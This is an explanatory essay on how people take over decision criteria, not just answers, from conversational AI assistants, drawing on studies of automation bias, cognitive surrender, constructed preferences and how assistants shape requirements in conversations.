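# How users hand over decision criteria, not just decisions, to conversational AI

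## Decisions and the criteria behind them

Conversational AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that reply to questions and requests in ordinary language. People use them to look things up and draft text, and also bring them decisions, such as which flat to rent, whether a rash needs a doctor, or whether it would be wrong to miss a friend's wedding. Any answer to these questions depends on criteria. To recommend one flat over another, for example, a person or a program has to treat some features of flats as more important than others.

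Someone who asks an assistant for a decision may take only the answer, or may also adopt the standard behind it and keep applying it weeks later without the assistant. The two cases look alike at the time of the decision.

A *decision criterion* is a standard that a person uses to judge options or claims. It can be a weight, a threshold, a rule of evidence or a limit on what is allowed. A *verdict* is the answer reached by applying a criterion to one question. *Answer deference* means accepting an assistant's verdict in one case while keeping one's own criteria. Its best-known form is automation bias, the habit of following an automated recommendation instead of checking it, even when it is wrong. *Criterion adoption* means taking on the assistant's standard and using it in later judgements too. For example, a diner who lets the waiter pick the wine has deferred on an answer, but if she comes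 away convinced that good wine has to be dry, she has adopted a criterion that will change what she orders at other restaurants.

The same advice can rest on different criteria. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, describe a parent weighing a promotion against time with the children. One adviser recommends keeping the family time because being present is how a parent cares for children. Another recommends the same because saying no now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. An adviser could also put family first and recommend the promotion, since the extra money will help to care for the children in the long run.

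The researchers used a questionnaire about values to build AI advisers along these lines for each of 121 participants, then showed participants the advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. Participants most often chose to ask advice from the adviser that argued from their own values but reached the opposite decision. It got 40% of the choices, about ten points more than the adviser that matched only the decision and eight more than the one that matched both. Chance would give each of the three advisers a third, so the preference is modest. The study also inferred each participant's decision from the questionnaire scores, so the "opposite" decision may not have been the opposite of what the participant would have decided. Still, people evidently respond separately to a recommendation and to the values behind it.

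### Good enough, true, permissible

Some criteria determine when an option is good enough, such as how much weight a tenant gives rent against travel time and how good a flat has to be before they stop looking. Others determine when to accept a claim as true. A tenant who believes a listing's "25 minutes to the centre" requires less evidence than one who makes the journey on a weekday morning. A third kind determines what is permissible, whatever the advantages. A tenant may refuse to overstate their income on an application, even to get the best flat in town.

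An assistant's reply can imply any of these without stating it. "That's a good deal" implies a threshold for a good deal, and "you have enough to go on" implies a rule about how much is enough. "Everyone rounds up a little on these forms" implies a fairly loose limit on how much rounding up is acceptable.

Rules for judging evidence are easier to test than other criteria. Anyone can check whether a train journey takes 25 minutes or 50, and can count how often a given rule leads to false beliefs about such facts. How much a person should mind the journey can't be tested this way.

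### A model of a choice

A simple model makes the distinction exact. The chooser lists the features that matter, marks each option on each feature, multiplies each mark by a weight that expresses how much the feature counts, and adds up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the option's score on the first feature, w₁ is that feature's weight, and the weights sum to 1. The chooser first rules out options that break a limit, then scores the rest and accepts an option only if it reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the chooser keeps looking.

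A user is comparing two flats on rent and commute, scoring each out of ten (higher is better). Flat A is cheap but far from work, and flat B is expensive but close. The user cares mostly about money, so they weight rent at 0.7 and commute at 0.3, which puts A ahead by 7.5 to 6.2. They then ask an assistant, whose answer rests on weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which put B ahead by 7.4 to 6.0. The assistant recommends B and the user agrees to take it. Then the landlord pulls out, and the next month the user is comparing flats C and D without the assistant.

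| Flat | Rent | Commute | Score on the user's weights (0.7, 0.3) | Score on the assistant's weights (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

If the user merely deferred the first time, the user still uses the old weights and C scores higher, 7.1 to 5.9. If the user adopted the assistant's weights, D scores higher, 6.8 to 6.2. The user took B the first time in both cases, so only the second choice shows which kind of handover took place.

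Even that test is rough. B overtakes A once the weight on rent drops below five ninths (about 0.56), but D overtakes C only below 0.5. A user whose weight on rent had fallen from 0.7 to 0.55 would sincerely prefer B but still pick C a month later, so the test would miss a real change. Picking D wouldn't prove adoption either, since a month of bad trains could change the weights without an assistant. Researchers who want to detect adoption therefore need a comparison group and either many choices or a measure of the weights themselves.

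Small changes in the weights can reverse a ranking. The UK government's guide for policy analysts, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives an example with four options and four criteria. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15%, one option leads its nearest rival by 85 to 78.5. Moving five points from the first criterion and five from the last to the second puts the rival ahead by 83 to 82.5, even though the options themselves have not changed.

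The same guide warns analysts not to set weights by importance alone. Safety matters a great deal in a family car, but if all the cars on a shortlist are about equally safe, it does little to distinguish them and should get a low weight. A weight therefore depends on the scale as well as on the person. The flat example works because a 9 on rent means the same rent in both months. If the user had scored flats relative to whatever was on the market that week, the weights could have changed for good reasons even if the user's priorities had not.

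People seldom do this arithmetic. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) compares the weighted sum, which it calls the weighted additive rule, with the shortcuts people use instead. One shortcut is to drop every option below a cutoff on the most important feature, then do the same with the next feature, until a single option remains. Another is to choose the option that is best on the most important feature and ignore the other features. The same person will switch between strategies as the number of options grows or time runs short, and in the paper's simulations several shortcuts did better than the full sum under time pressure.

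The weights in the example are a way to represent the user's priorities, and the user need not think in numbers like 0.7 and 0.3. The distinction between decisions and criteria also holds when people use simpler rules such as cutoffs, because a cutoff is a criterion too. A user who picks up the rule "first throw out anything over 40 minutes" from an assistant has adopted a criterion just as much as a user whose weights have changed.

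### Where an assistant's standards enter

An assistant can affect this choice in several ways. It can change a score, by telling the user that the trains from A are worse than the timetable suggests. It can change the weights. It can add a feature the user had not thought of, such as noise, or leave out one the user cares about but forgot to mention. It can move a limit, by treating a rounded-up income as normal. It can also move the threshold. With the adopted weights and a threshold of 6.5, the user takes D, which scores 6.8. If the assistant has also persuaded the user to raise the threshold to 7, the user rejects D and keeps searching. All of these change the user's standards except the change of score, which is mostly a change in what the user believes about the flat.

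An assistant can influence the criteria behind a decision without recommending anything. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes someone offered a better-paid job in another city, whose partner prefers to stay. An assistant that sets out both sides and leaves the choice open still selects which considerations to raise and how much attention each one gets. In the paper's experiment with 200 US adults, conversations with assistants instructed to recommend nothing moved people's reported priorities towards personal interests, compared with reading a fixed set of AI-written considerations. The shift had largely faded by the next task. It therefore falls short of criterion adoption, which has to reach later judgements, but it does show that people's criteria can change when the assistant gives no verdict to defer to.

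Assistants also weight criteria in ways that nobody chose for the case at hand. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models, released between 2024 and early 2026, make 240 choices between pairs of hotel rooms. The rooms differed in view, floor, price, access to the hotel club and a few other features. The researchers told the models that the user relied on the assistant for all decisions and, in the baseline condition, gave no information about the user's tastes. They used the choices to estimate how much weight a model gave each feature, then divided that by the weight it gave price. The result is the amount of money the model would in effect have the user pay for the feature.

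The models' choices were compared with an earlier study of human preferences at a Hong Kong hotel. People valued club access at HK$437, while the models' choices implied values of HK$849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$1,874 for Llama 3.3 70B. People valued a harbour view at HK$771, more than the HK$264, HK$116 and HK$511 implied by the models' choices, in the same order. A traveller who left the booking to one of these models would tend to get club access more often, and a harbour view less often, than those people would have chosen. The human figures come from one hotel and aren't necessarily the right values.

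The models' weights also changed easily. When the researchers shortened the club's description, dropping the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's figure fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. When the prompt described the user as a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. The weights that users might gradually absorb from an assistant therefore depend on the model, what the user has revealed and how long a feature's description is.

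Assistants always have some standard because of how they are trained. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model first learns from a large body of text. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its replies, commonly through a second model that predicts those ratings, and on artificial examples generated from written guidelines. Anthropic uses the constitution it wrote for its model, Claude, to generate practice conversations and rankings of possible replies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's guidelines, describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" at how to behave when nobody has specified a preference. The company acknowledges that intelligence alone cannot settle trade-offs of ethics and values.

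### Skill, belief and learning

Adopting an assistant's criteria is different from losing a skill, though the two are easily confused. A user who always asks an assistant to compare flats may get worse at comparing them and still want the same things from a flat. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and whose values are unharmed by the change. Conversely, a user can be good at comparing flats but rely on someone else's judgement of how much each feature matters. The two are still connected, because working out what one wants from a flat is itself a skill, and a person who has stopped practising it may have fewer preferences of their own to set against a ready-made standard.

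A change in a person's factual beliefs is different from a change in their criteria. Sharma and colleagues imagine a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to think the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, which leaves them with wrong facts but the same criteria. Or the person might know what is there but, under pressure in the conversation, come to believe that economic needs should override environmental protection, which changes their criteria. Sharma and colleagues also describe a version in which the person keeps an accurate picture and their own values, but has an assistant draft a public comment to save time and sends something that does not express their position.

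The flat example shows the difference between changing a user's beliefs and changing their criteria. On the user's original weights, A would score 6.3 even if its commute mark fell to zero, which still beats B's 6.2. A change of weights could therefore lead the user to choose B, but bad news about A's commute could not. Beliefs and criteria are harder to separate in conversation. "Long commutes wear people down more than they expect" is a factual claim that also gives the user a reason to change a weight.

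A user who hears that claim, checks it against their own experience and decides to give commuting more weight has deliberately learned a better standard. This user will pick D next month, as will a user who absorbed the assistant's weights without noticing, but the two differ in how they hold the standard. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) examines people who take on a value from outside "without adapting it" to their own circumstances. Nguyen describes a couple who, on a long European holiday with friends, skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not reached the daily step goals on their fitness trackers. Someone else might use the same tracker as a rough measure of health, check after a few months whether they feel better, and change or drop the target if they do not. Consent does not distinguish these cases, because Nguyen also counts values that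 people adopt knowingly and willingly as capture if those values come to dominate their reasoning without being adapted.

Value capture is narrower than criterion adoption, which includes a modest shift in the weight given to a single criterion. The closest match is what Nguyen calls application capture, in which people keep their stated values but make daily decisions by an outside measure. For example, an academic still says and believes that truth and understanding are what matter, but judges each new article by its citations. Similarly, the flat-hunter says "I mainly care about the rent" and signs for D. Asking such users what they value would reveal no change. An observer also couldn't tell from their choices alone whether they had learned the standard or merely absorbed it. The observer would have to see whether they notice when it serves them badly, and whether they then abandon it.

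## Following an assistant's answers: automation bias and cognitive surrender

The worry that people follow machines too readily developed in aviation, where computers took over jobs such as calculating routes and monitoring engines for faults. In *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka describes two kinds of error that make up automation bias. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to report it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it.

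In one of the experiments, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students beforehand that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

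Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did so even though they underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. Students with the aid still did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

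### Why people do not check

The students knew that the gauges were better evidence than the aid. They may have given the gauges too little weight, or not looked at them at all. To find out which, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine a cockpit in which the computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show the other engine failing. She asked them 18 times which engine they would shut down, each time changing how reliable she said the two sources were. When each choice was scored as +1 for the computer or −1 for the gauges, the average was 0.01. The students mostly went with the more reliable source, and had no clear preference when the two were equally reliable. A similar scenario about a car gave an average of −0.01.

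Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they trust a computer over a gauge when they can see both. If so, the students in the simulator showed a pure case of answer deference, since they still had a sound rule of evidence but didn't apply it. This inference is indirect, because the students who answered the scenarios were not the ones who flew the simulator.

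Researchers have explained the failure to check by attention, effort and trust. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and offered a single account based on attention. They found that people monitor automation poorly when several manual tasks compete for their attention at the same time. Saved effort is a less obvious explanation of Skitka's results, because students with the aid found the task just as hard as students without it, said they tried just as hard, and were no better at following the target. Trust, or at least a feeling that the aid was in charge, mattered more. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

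In a further experiment, neither adding a second crew member nor putting the word "Verify" on the screen made a difference. Telling students that they had to check every instruction had no reliable effect. Teaching them about the two kinds of error cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

### From warning lights to conversation

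Experts also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review also says that language models may make automation bias worse because they write fluently and confidently, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

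Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In one of the four experiments, participants who had a conversation with a language model were persuaded much more than those who saw only a line stating the assistant's answer. In another, participants followed a language model 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time. The researchers had instructed the models to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, so an ordinary assistant may well have less influence.

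### Shaw and Nave's experiments

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition, or System 1, and slow deliberation, or System 2. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) add AI as a System 3 that operates outside the brain. They distinguish two ways to use it. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over part of a task but keeps reasoning about the whole, as with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

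Shaw and Nave ran three experiments, registering their hypotheses in advance. Including a small extra online sample, the experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person's attempt at one question. The questions were seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

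Participants with access to the AI could open a chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer on about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest. It added a short explanation to each answer.

In the first experiment, run in a laboratory, 238 people had the chat and 121 did not. People with the chat opened it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People without the chat solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when the AI was right, about 25 points more, and 31.5% when it was wrong, just over 14 points fewer (the paper's abstract gives 15). The accuracy figures for people with the chat include puzzles on which they never opened it.

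Access to the chat also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although the AI was wrong about half the time. Confidence did not fall reliably among those who happened to get more wrong answers from it.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Everyone could use the chat except on one randomly placed baseline puzzle, where the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who used the chat at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles when the AI was right, well above what people without a time limit solved alone, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. Once people had opened the chat, the time limit hardly affected how often they followed wrong answers (74.6% without a limit, 72.3% with one).

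The third experiment had 450 online participants. Some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without bonuses or feedback, and followed slightly more of its correct answers. Since the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which caused the difference.

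| Puzzles solved | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The bonus and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered scores by 11.7 points without the bonus and feedback and by 18.7 points with them. The baseline in this experiment was again a single puzzle per person, so the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that wrong advice became less harmful.

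In the first two experiments, people who said they trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often. Across all three, people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less affected by whether the AI was right.

### How much of this is surrender?

The follow rate of 80% overstates the AI's influence. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, and the AI's wrong answers were mistakes that people tend to make anyway, so some of those who followed the AI would have given the same answer without it. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the AI's influence. If people who left the chat closed did as well as the group that had no chat, the 14-point drop came entirely from the puzzles on which people opened the chat, where accuracy fell by about 27 points. This estimate is rough because people who open a chat may be worse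 at puzzles than people who don't.

Shaw and Nave also did not measure how carefully participants checked the AI's answers. They counted a trial as surrender if the participant opened the chat, got a wrong answer and gave it as their own, which happened on 73.2% of the trials where the chat was wrong. A participant would count as having surrendered even if they had worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle themselves, reached the wrong answer of 10 cents and then found that the AI agreed.

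People are more resistant to an assistant's answer when they have already committed to their own. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave US medical licensing exam questions to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered, read a model's analysis and could then revise their answers. When the model was wrong, 10.3% of those who had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, and all eight models did more good than harm.

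That 10.3% is not directly comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80%, because it leaves out everyone who was wrong to begin with. In addition, Cheng and colleagues showed everyone an analysis, while Shaw and Nave counted only people who had asked for help, many of whom may not have had an answer of their own.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring still. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, checked whether physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classification program could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The test looked for systematic differences, so it could have missed occasional copying.

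### What follow rates cannot show

Suppose two people ask an assistant about the bat-and-ball puzzle, read a tidy explanation of the wrong answer, "10 cents", and type 10. The first still believes that the numbers have to add up, and would have caught the mistake if she had done the arithmetic. The second has picked up a looser rule from the assistant's replies: a short, confident explanation is enough to settle a question. He will later apply that rule elsewhere, such as to a salesman's claims. The first person has deferred only on an answer, while the second has adopted a criterion. A study would record the same data for both, because each opened the chat, followed it and got the puzzle wrong.

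Adopting an assistant's criterion can also make people follow its answers less. Someone might learn from the assistant, on an early puzzle, to test an answer by putting it back into the question, then use that test on the next puzzle and reject the assistant's wrong answer. Shaw and Nave's scoring would count this as cognitive offloading, not surrender, although the test came from the assistant. A follow rate, high or low, therefore doesn't show whether people have adopted an assistant's criteria.

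Each puzzle in Shaw and Nave's experiments has one right answer, and everyone agrees on what makes it right, unlike in a choice between two flats. But people can still differ in how much checking they want before accepting an answer. Shaw and Nave suggest that fluent, confident output lowers this threshold. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect on whether people answer at all. A lasting drop in the threshold would be a change of criterion, but Shaw and Nave's experiments did not record what people checked or follow them into later tasks.

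In the second experiment, people with no time limit solved the baseline puzzle 46.9% of the time, although many had already used the AI on other puzzles. The rate was almost the same, 45.8%, among people in the first experiment who never had the AI. This suggests that using the AI did not make people more careless on their own, but the evidence is weak because the comparison is between different groups and some people reached the baseline puzzle before they had opened the chat.

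Skitka's engine scenarios were better suited to showing what standard people used. Participants saw both sources, knew how reliable each was and made many choices, so their answers showed how much weight they gave to the computer. Giving people a similar set of choices after they had spent time with an assistant could measure the weights needed to test for adoption.

### When following is sensible

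Following an adviser who is usually right is a reasonable policy, even though it sometimes leads to mistakes. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article based on interviews with them, adds that deferring may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where the AI is more accurate than people.

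Their own results support the point more strongly than they suggest. In the first experiment, access to the AI gained people 25.2 points when it was right and cost them 14.3 when it was wrong. If the AI is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, the average effect is:

change in accuracy = 25.2*p* − 14.3(1 − *p*)

The gain from using the AI is positive whenever *p*, the share of answers the AI gets right, is above about 0.36. Even with an AI that was wrong half the time, people did about five points better than they would have alone. With one that was right 90% of the time, the gain would be about 21 points. The calculation assumes that people would use a better AI in the same way, and that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. The second assumption is reasonable for puzzles but not for drug doses.

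"Surrender" is therefore a loaded word for what Shaw and Nave's participants did. It fits Skitka's students better, because they had gauges in front of them that they knew were always right. Shaw and Nave's participants could check the AI's answers only against their own reasoning, and people without help got most of these puzzles wrong. In the Wharton article, Nave describes surrender as adopting the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". The experiments did not test whether participants recognized it, since someone who knowingly left a puzzle to the chatbot would get the same score as someone who forgot that the answer was not their own.

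Sensible deference requires some way of noticing when the adviser is unreliable, and feedback makes a large difference. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so constant errors did not make the assistant less persuasive. Even with feedback, people sometimes followed an unreliable assistant. In the first experiment, the last question was one the participant had felt especially unsure about. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of people on that question, when about 40% would have switched by chance.

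Participants who got feedback could judge the assistant by a standard of their own, whether its answers were true. They could do this only because someone knew the correct answers. Philosophers have defended deference to better-informed authorities on questions well beyond arithmetic and puzzles, but many everyday decisions never produce a correct answer to compare with the advice.

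## How criteria for good enough form during a conversation

A person looking for a flat may not settle how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth until they have to choose. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while choosing instead of retrieving it from memory. If people work out some of their criteria while deciding, whoever lists the options and names their features helps to shape those criteria. When people decide with an AI assistant, the assistant often does much of this listing and naming.

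### The question changes the weights

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. The bets in each pair were worth about the same on average, but one was fairly safe and the other was a long shot. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

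Of the students, 127 (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had picked the safe bet, even though people should ask more for the bet they prefer. Real money made these reversals less common. But in a later experiment, 14 students who played for cash and could reconsider each answer twice still asked more for the long shot in 56% of the cases where they had picked the safe bet.

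Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to how people price a bet. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, so the prize counts for more in the price. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the odds count for more.

The same thing happens without gambling. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes a choice between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked that programme. People gave lives far more weight relative to money when they chose than when they stated a figure.

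Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992) made the idea that people construct preferences as they choose a central theme of their review, *Behavioral Decision Research*. *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) argues that because consumers have limited mental capacity, they often have no well-defined preferences and construct them with whatever strategy suits the task.

Not every preference is constructed during a conversation. Slovic notes that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, received feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. A person choosing a flat has little of that. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a paper on consumer research, agrees with an earlier critic that the field may have gone too far in treating preferences as constructed, and argues that inherent preferences,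 or dispositions, are everywhere. Someone who can't sleep through traffic noise already dislikes it before reading any listings, but how much rent they would pay to escape it is much more likely to be constructed as they choose.

Slovic also reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about doctors who lay out the treatments and leave the choice to the patient. If the patient's preferences form during the consultation, the doctor helps construct them, and MacLean thinks the doctor should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. An assistant that lays out options for a user is in a similar position.

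### From a vague request to a draft

Suppose someone types "plan a day in Manhattan for me and my mother". The message doesn't mention a budget, how far the mother can walk or whether either of them likes museums. The assistant can ask about these, or it can assume a moderate budget and a full day of sightseeing and start planning.

The assistant then names features of a good day, such as short walks between stops and a famous view. Some of these may be new to the user. *Beyond Tools* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven heavy users of AI assistants. One, a man who considered himself socially unaware, described choosing gifts with ChatGPT, which asked him whether the recipient usually wore gold or silver. When he was deciding between wine and champagne for a party, it brought up the purpose of the event and what each drink would imply. He valued this because it showed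 him how much there was to consider. Another participant worried about being confined to the options the assistant suggested.

The assistant then drafts a plan, perhaps a timetable with opening hours and walking times. The user replies that the walk after lunch is too long. The timetable gives no prices, so the user is less likely to object to the cost. After two more rounds, the plan meets every standard raised in the conversation, and "a good day" has come to mean a day with short walks and no queues. The user may sincerely agree with these standards, but some came from the assistant's assumptions, and others arose only because the draft made them easy to notice.

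### The price of an hour's wait

Filling a gap often means setting a trade-off that the user never stated. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) measured such trade-offs in six models from 2024 and early 2025. They told each model that a user relied on it to independently make all their decisions. In one scenario, the user had just arrived for an appointment and could get a partial refund by waiting longer. The model had to accept or decline the offer in one word.

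The researchers varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 and found the amount at which a model would accept it half the time. They did the same for walking to another location, waiting longer for a food delivery when there was nothing to eat at home, and taking a painful but harmless electric shock in an experiment.

| Model | 60 minutes' wait | 5 km walk | 60 minutes' delay to food | Shock at half of pain tolerance |
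|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

One model valued an hour of the user's time 55 times as highly as another did. Small changes in wording also changed the values. When the user made the request in the first person, GPT-4o's price for the hour fell from €5.32 to €2.49 and Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. Llama's price rose from €0.96 in English to more than €1,000 in Chinese. Most of the models also rejected or undervalued money that came with no inconvenience in at least one scenario, sometimes on the grounds that the offer was suspicious.

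The study did not compare the models with people, who would also differ, since an hour means something different to a retired person and to a parent with a child to collect. The one-word format also prevented the models from asking the user, which would have been the obvious response. The results therefore describe what these models did when they had to guess, and newer models may guess differently. The hotel-room experiment by Reusens and colleagues, which included a 2026 model, still found large gaps between models.

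A user who sees only "Yes" learns that the offer was good enough, but not that the model's threshold for the trade-off was 20 cents an hour. This makes the standard hard to object to, but also hard to pick up from a single answer.

### Tracing requirements through a conversation

In real conversations, users and assistants both contribute standards, often in response to each other. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, developed a method called CoTrace to separate the contributions. It treats a goal as an outcome plus a set of requirements:

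g = (o, R), where R = {r₁, …, rₖ}

The outcome o is what the conversation should produce, such as a one-day itinerary for Manhattan. Each requirement r is a criterion for one task, and is the smallest condition that someone could check with a yes or no, such as "include a rest stop after lunch". An outcome can have parts with their own requirements, such as an afternoon plan within the itinerary.

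CoTrace uses language models to split every message into small actions and label each one as *shaping* (proposing a goal, idea or constraint), *executing* (producing the work) or neither. The models then list the requirements and record who created, revised or deleted each one. Finally, they score how much earlier actions influenced each requirement, from 0 (unrelated) to 5. A score of 4 or 5 means direct influence, where the action explicitly introduces, changes or justifies the requirement. A score of 1 to 3 means indirect influence, where the action only supplies the context that led to the requirement.

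The contribution of a speaker p to a requirement r, in a role ρ such as shaping, is the sum of the scores I of all the actions a that the speaker performed in that role:

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

Suppose an assistant drafts a day with five museums, and the user replies, "Add a rest stop after lunch." The user gets 5 points for shaping because they introduced the requirement. If the scoring model rates the crowded draft as a moderate influence on that requirement, the assistant gets 2 points. Those points go to its execution total because writing a draft counts as execution, so it gets none for shaping.

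Kim and colleagues checked samples of the output by hand and found it more than 90% accurate. They then applied CoTrace to 638 public conversation logs: 293 about writing, 177 about programming, 92 about data analysis and 76 about planning. Many of the logs come from older models. The OpenAI logs used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, the Google logs used Gemini 2.5 or earlier, and the model is unknown for the Grok and Perplexity logs.

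The assistants contributed at least 96% of the execution but 11–26% of the shaping, depending on the type of task, so by this measure people mostly set their own goals. The assistants rarely influenced the overall outcome, but they had more influence on its parts and the most on individual requirements. In the chat logs, they contributed 33% of the requirements in writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis.

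People can therefore decide what they want and still leave much of what counts as "good enough" to the assistant. For example, a user decides to spend a day in Manhattan, and the assistant limits it to three stops. Assistants were most active in technical tasks, where they often added checks and constraints that users seldom mention. Programmers may welcome these additions. In planning, which is closer to a personal decision, the assistants' requirements mostly resembled users' own.

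The 11–26% probably understates how much assistants influence users' standards, because a draft's effect on the user's next request counts towards execution. Such effects were common. As conversations went on, users created more and more requirements that the assistant had indirectly prompted. Kim and colleagues classified 30 user-created requirements by type of influence. Something the assistant had produced, such as a draft, prompted 60% of them. The assistant prompted only 10% by steering the conversation, for instance by suggesting next steps.

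The pattern was different for 30 requirements created by assistants. In 47% of them, the assistant had made a broad goal or an implied preference concrete. In another 37%, the user had steered the conversation, for example by asking for a recommendation. These percentages come from small samples that the researchers classified by hand.

### Vague requests and silent agents

Assistants set more of the requirements when users specify less. Kim and colleagues tested this with simulated users, using Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro to play both sides of the conversation. Assistants normally created 31% of the requirements. This rose to 70% when the simulated users gave only vague directions, and to 51% when they asked open questions such as "could you look into those topics?" After one simulated user suggested that a navigation problem in mathematics might be relevant to a literature review,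 the assistant required, among other things, that the review be a single flowing narrative without subheadings.

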